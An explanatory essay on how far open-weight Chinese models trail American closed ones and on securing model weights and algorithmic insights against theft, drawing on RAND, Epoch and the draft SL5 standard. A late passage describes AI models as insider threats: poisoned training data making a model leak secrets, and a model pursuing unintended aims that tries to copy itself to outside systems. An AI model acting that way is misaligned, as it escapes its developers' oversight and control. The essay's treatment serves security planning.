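The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of the American lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap using an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, it looks for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score.

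On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The 93 days include time that passed after Moonshot had caught up with Fable 5.1. The gap was 53 days when Moonshot first released its model on 24 October, and 64 days when it published the weights on 4 November. The 53-day gap is closest to a lead in the sense used for the historical cases. The 93-day figure measures the age, in early December, of the American technology that the best open-weight model could match.

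The gap is wider in cybersecurity:

| Measure | When published | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months on average since January |
| General ability, Raschka | December 2026 | About 3 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, produced two of these estimates. The cybersecurity figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models released in March and April, while the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out just after Epoch made this comparison.

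The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, the best open-weight model matched closed models released four months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require planning over many steps, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the closed models' lead had narrowed. But it cautioned that two American models released in April 2026 had made unusually large advances that open-weight models might not repeat.

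Test scores may also make the gap look smaller than it is in practice. When Epoch gave six leading models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work, the closed models did best on clearly defined jobs such as coding, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a model can match another on an index and still be less useful at work.

### Why the true lead may be longer

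All these comparisons measure from the date a company releases a model, although the company may have had it for some time. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. The company must have had a working version before the first of those dates.

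Chinese companies also have models before they release them, so the true lead depends on which side waits longer:

*lead = gap between releases + American company's wait − Chinese company's wait*

Suppose the American company had its model for 120 days before releasing it and the Chinese company had its own for 30, both invented numbers. With the 53-day gap between Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the American lead would be 53 + 120 − 30, or 143 days. The lead would be 53 days if both companies waited equally long, and shorter if the Chinese company waited longer than the American one.

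Delaying a model's release also gives some protection against distillation, because rivals can't query a model they can't use. An American company that kept its best model for internal research could therefore build a lead that no public test would reveal. The company would lose that protection at once if a rival stole the weights. A Chinese company or government agency could also have a closed model better than anything China has published, in which case the open-weight gap would overstate the American lead.

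### China's proposed export controls

China has begun to guard its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad. The draft exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

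The proposal suggests that officials in Beijing think Chinese companies now have AI secrets worth keeping. If the rules led those companies to publish fewer weights, foreign competitors would have less to study. The draft does not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could still test Chinese models and try to distil them.

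## How AI secrets differ in size, copyability and workforce

A company that distils a rival's model gets an imitation of it, while a thief who copies the weights gets the model itself. A thief who learns an algorithmic insight gets a way to build better models later. Weights and insights differ so much in size that a good defence for one may barely protect the other.

### A terabyte or a conversation

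Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, and its developer stores each one in a single byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief sending it out over a connection of one gigabit per second would need:

*8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours*

RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, put the size of leading models' weights in the terabytes and expected it to grow. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, but stealing it over a slow network connection takes a long time, which helps the defender. The transfer would take 93 days at one megabit per second and about two and a half years at a tenth of that speed. The thief could shorten these times by storing each weight less precisely, which would make the model somewhat worse.

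A company can therefore protect weights by physically limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A limit of one megabit per second would still let out about 20,000 words of plain text each second, so people could keep using the model. The same limit would not protect an algorithmic insight, because a thousand-word explanation could leave in a twentieth of a second.

People can also carry an insight out in their heads. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The closest historical match is the two-stage principle of the hydrogen bomb, which John Wheeler summarized in five short sentences.

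Not every insight is so small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list four properties that make one easier or harder to protect:

| Property | Easier to protect | Harder to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code | A trick that takes a few sentences to explain |
| Access | Only a small research team needs it | Many engineers need it to do their jobs |
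| Location | One controlled store of code | Code, slides, messages and people's memories |
| Visibility from outside | A training method that leaves no obvious trace | The idea of a model that reasons before it answers |

They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The B-29 was hard to copy partly because it had so many parts, but an important AI idea can be short and simple.

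Of the 44 methods of attack they describe, six are specific to insights. These include drawing a secret out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The experts worried more about people than about hacking. Weights are easier than insights to keep on a few guarded servers, though companies have not always done so. Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI, said in a talk called *Security* that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops.

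### What a thief can do with each

A thief who has a model's weights needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run it, according to RAND's 2024 report. The architecture is the way the model's parts fit together, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, whereas training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million.

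The Soviet Union spent four years turning the plutonium bomb design into a bomb. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would skip most of the equivalent work, but would still need many chips to serve millions of users. Copies are also hard to get back. RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

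Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how valuable a stolen insight could be with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. A rival that learned this method before its inventors published it would still have had to train its own language model, but could then have made that model and all its successors much more useful. A thief without the chips or engineers to do this could sell the insight to someone who had them.

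Both kinds of stolen secret go out of date. If algorithmic progress triples what a given amount of compute can achieve each year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report, then someone using old insights is behind by:

*disadvantage = 3^(age in years)*

| Age of the stolen insights | Extra compute needed for the same result |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3 times |
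| 2 years | 9 times |

The same arithmetic applies to copied chips, though chips improve more slowly. Chip performance doubles every two years, so a copier who is six months late is behind by a factor of only about 1.2.

Stolen weights become outdated even faster, because newer models also benefit from larger training runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with better algorithms, that makes a fifteenfold gain each year, so a model trained six months ago is behind by a factor of about 3.9.

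The threefold figure comes from language models built between 2012 and 2023, and progress may be faster or slower now. It is also an average, and some insights stay useful much longer than others. A company with good researchers can combine old stolen insights with new ideas. A rich rival could also make up a factor of 1.7 by buying more chips.

A single theft therefore helps for a limited time. A rival that wants to keep up by stealing needs an insider who stays in place or an undetected intrusion. East German industry depended on the same kind of steady supply of stolen technology.

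This reasoning may not apply to the theft of a model that could itself do AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worried most about this kind of theft in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The thief could use many copies of the model to produce new insights, and would then no longer depend on stealing them. But the copies would need chips to run experiments, so a rival with few chips would gain less.

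### How many people know

According to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, and Anthropic had started that year with 85. By March 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year (Fortune 2026, citing the Financial Times). If it kept to that plan, at least 44% of its December staff would have joined since March. Many of them work in sales or on products and don't need to know research secrets.

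The Manhattan Project was much larger, with about 125,000 people at its peak, but most of them knew little about the bomb. By one official's count in 1950, only about 150 people in the United States would have known how to make it. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that thousands of people across the leading AI companies had access to the most important secrets, though he thought only dozens at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough.

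There is little public data on staff turnover at AI companies, so it is hard to compare their turnover with that of the Manhattan Project, which employed about four times as many people over its life as at its peak. Turnover matters more for AI because a researcher who moves to a competitor can use a compact idea on the first day, whereas a construction worker who left Oak Ridge could not have built a uranium plant.

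Nationality is also hard to measure. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites a measure, based on where people took their first degree, by which nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. It doesn't show how many Chinese citizens work at American AI companies, or how many of them any government could pressure. Three of the four known spies at Los Alamos were Americans, so screening by origin would have missed most of them. Such screening could also drive away people as useful as the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen.

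The FBI did not know about the Manhattan Project at first, so AI Frontiers overstates the vetting when it describes the FBI as rigorously checking everyone on the project. But the government at least had the power to investigate people. A private company cannot see everything that government investigators can, and a full government background check can take months or years.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes foreign governments recruiting insiders at American AI companies and using deception to get people hired for remote jobs. Ordinary identity and background checks may not catch a state-backed candidate. Companies that rely only on these checks also can't see classified warnings about who is trying to get in.

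AI researchers, like the physicists of 1939, come from a field with a strong habit of publishing. When the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to keep fission research from the Nazis, most of his colleagues resisted, and Niels Bohr said that secrecy must never enter physics. AI companies published most of their important ideas until the early 2020s, and by 2024 the leading American ones had largely stopped, according to Aschenbrenner. But their staff still live in the same city as their competitors' staff and sometimes go to the same parties.

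### The chance of at least one spy

Suppose that each person with access to a secret has the same small probability, *p*, of being a spy. For a group of *n* people, the chance that it contains at least one is:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

Los Alamos had four known spies among several thousand staff, or roughly 0.1%. With *p* at 0.1%, the formula gives:

| People with access | Chance of at least one spy |
|---|---|
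| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 4,500 | 99% |

The value of *p* is a guess. The known rate of spies across the whole Manhattan Project was far lower, and if *p* is 0.01%, a group of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of containing a spy.

The formula also treats each person's chance of spying as independent of everyone else's. But spies often recruit people they know. Julius Rosenberg brought in his brother-in-law, and John Walker his brother and son. If spies cluster this way, the same average number of them is spread over fewer groups, so the formula somewhat overstates the chance that a group has at least one. On the other hand, a foreign intelligence service will concentrate on the people with the best access, which raises *p* for them. If *p* is 0.5% in a core group of 100, the chance of at least one spy rises to 39%.

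Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 helps a company about as much as making each person ten times less likely to spy. The cut is also easier to verify, because a company can count the names on an access list but can never be sure how well its vetting worked. Some of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. As a partial solution, RAND suggested giving most researchers tools that let them use the weights without being able to copy them.

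AI models now also have some of an employee's access. A coding assistant may be able to read much of a company's code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that it could reveal one team's secrets to a user on another. An attacker could also plant material in a model's training data to make it leak secrets later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) adds that such models increase the damage a malicious employee can do.

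*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats some models as insider threats. Such a model might be under an attacker's control, or it might pursue aims its developers did not intend and try to copy itself to outside systems. The draft standard leaves defences specific to this problem for later versions.

The formula for spies does not apply well to AI agents, because a thousand agents running on the same model share the same weights, and a hidden flaw in one is probably in all of them. A company running a thousand agents may be no more likely to have a disloyal agent than a company running only one, but if one of its agents is disloyal, the rest may be too.

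### What a defence would take

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels for weights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Whom it should stop | People and time | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
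| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures for level 3 describe outside groups, since an insider has less money but already has access. RAND recommends independent layers of security, starting with two at level 3 and rising to four at level 4 and eight at level 5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another.

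In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible". Some of its experts thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

AI companies have mostly aimed lower. Google DeepMind placed itself at the bottom of its own five-step scale in 2024, according to Aschenbrenner. Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered threats from criminals, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covered state hackers only when they used broad, untargeted methods, though the company expected to need protection against state-level theft later. Other developers had made no public commitments on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

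Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the five levels to insights, mainly by increasing compartmentalisation at each level. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At level 3, there are formal compartments with code names, and staff may no longer do AI research on their own devices. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, employees face strict rules on foreign travel, and the company plants false information to trace leaks. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on insights remotely, and some staff may have to live on site.

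The lower levels add little burden, because they consist largely of good practice that many companies already follow. The top levels could change research a great deal. AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, as the scientists at Los Alamos did, and level 5 would prevent much of that. The experts mostly agreed that strict measures were useful but burdensome, and disagreed about whether a given secret justified them. Those with a background in intelligence tended to consider soundproofed, shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

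### A fortress for running models and one for building them

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a way to reach level 5 in data centers used only to run finished models. The design divides the system into separate parts and uses data diodes, which let information through in just one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check that the most important components behave as they should.

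RAND says companies could build such centres today with proven technology, a change from its view in 2024. But their software stays fixed, few people can enter, and outside connections are limited. RAND therefore recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects. It would be a poor fit for a laboratory, because researchers change their software often.

Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the laboratory as well. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

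Under the draft, researchers would work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay inside that network in "weight enclaves", each housed in a single building and fitted with hardware that caps how fast data can leave. Only code the company had tested and approved could run in the enclaves, so researchers would have to try new ideas elsewhere on the network. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave.

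This arrangement could be a serious problem for companies that train one model across several sites. They would have to move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training might be infeasible.

The rules for staff resemble an intelligence agency's. Employees would have one of five levels of access, answer questions modelled on the US government's security form and be rechecked every 13 to 18 months. Only those at the highest level could enter the secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them would have to be present. This may not be enough, because a private company's vetting is "inherently limited". Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need government help or new laws to vet staff properly.

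Some security work has to start years in advance, because chipmakers must design certain security features into a chip before they manufacture it and secure buildings take a long time to construct. Government guidance is less advanced. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that the US standards agency published in July, examines security gaps in AI data centres and gives basic recommendations.

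### The case for locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that companies should accept such measures quickly. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and thought the secrets they were developing could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. He estimated that American chip export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies perhaps threefold. A year of algorithmic progress is worth about as much as a threefold increase in compute.

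He also wanted the lead to be long enough for American companies to slow down and make very powerful AI safe. He thought one or two years would allow this, but that with only one or two months they would have to race.

Aschenbrenner cited quantitative trading firms, which trade using mathematical models, as evidence that companies can protect ideas. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy such a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. The example shows that even small secrets can be protected. But trading firms mainly have to worry about each other, and few have faced an intelligence agency willing to spend years trying to infiltrate them.

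He responded to fears of slower research by arguing that it is better to work at 90% of normal speed and keep an advantage than to work at full speed and have everything stolen. He added that no company would want to slow down alone, so each might reject measures that would benefit the country.

The comparison is less lopsided than he made it sound. A laboratory working at 90% speed loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. Against a rival that does its own research, the measures are worthwhile only if they set the rival back by more than that. They easily could if the rival depends on theft, but they might not if it would soon find the same ideas anyway. If the measures slowed the laboratory by 30%, they would have to set the rival back by more than 3.6 months a year.

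His 24 months ended in mid-2026, and the public lead of American models over Chinese ones in December was about three months. Leaks of the kind he feared could explain such a short lead, but so could distillation, published research and capable Chinese engineers, so the lead is only weak evidence that he was right.

### Doubts about whether a lockdown would work

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, doubted that engineers would tolerate isolation. He told AI Frontiers that they would "go work at a startup" if a company required them to live in rural North Dakota. Scientists did move to Los Alamos, but that was during a war, and no rival employer was offering them the same work.

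Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, replied that most people at an AI company do not need direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. This is a good answer for weights but a weaker one for insights, because more people need them in their daily work and they exist in far more places.

Another obstacle, Nevo said, was that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract its weights. RAND's 2026 design avoids much of this problem by cutting most of the connections, but this does not help a company whose business is selling access to its models.

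Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who favour much tighter security, warn in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that China could hide spying or sabotage tools in parts that existing supply chains deliver to American data centres. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, and most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. If the Harrises are right, secrets could leak through a company's equipment even if it vetted every employee.

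Another objection is that most AI research doesn't need this treatment. Bombers depend on electricity and jet engines, but governments never restricted the whole electrical industry to protect them. They bought what they needed on the open market and guarded the last few steps, where ordinary technology became a weapon. On this view, AI is more like electricity than an atomic bomb. An army has to add its own data, tools and plans before a general model is useful in war, and it can keep those secret without controlling the companies that built the model.

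The history of computer chips gives this view some support, since American companies sold chips openly for decades while the United States kept its lead. Jet engines support it less, as Britain learned after selling the Nene to Moscow. How far the argument applies to AI depends on how much work it takes to adapt a general model for military use. Planning an air campaign may take a lot of secret information, but a model already good at breaking into computer networks needs much less added.
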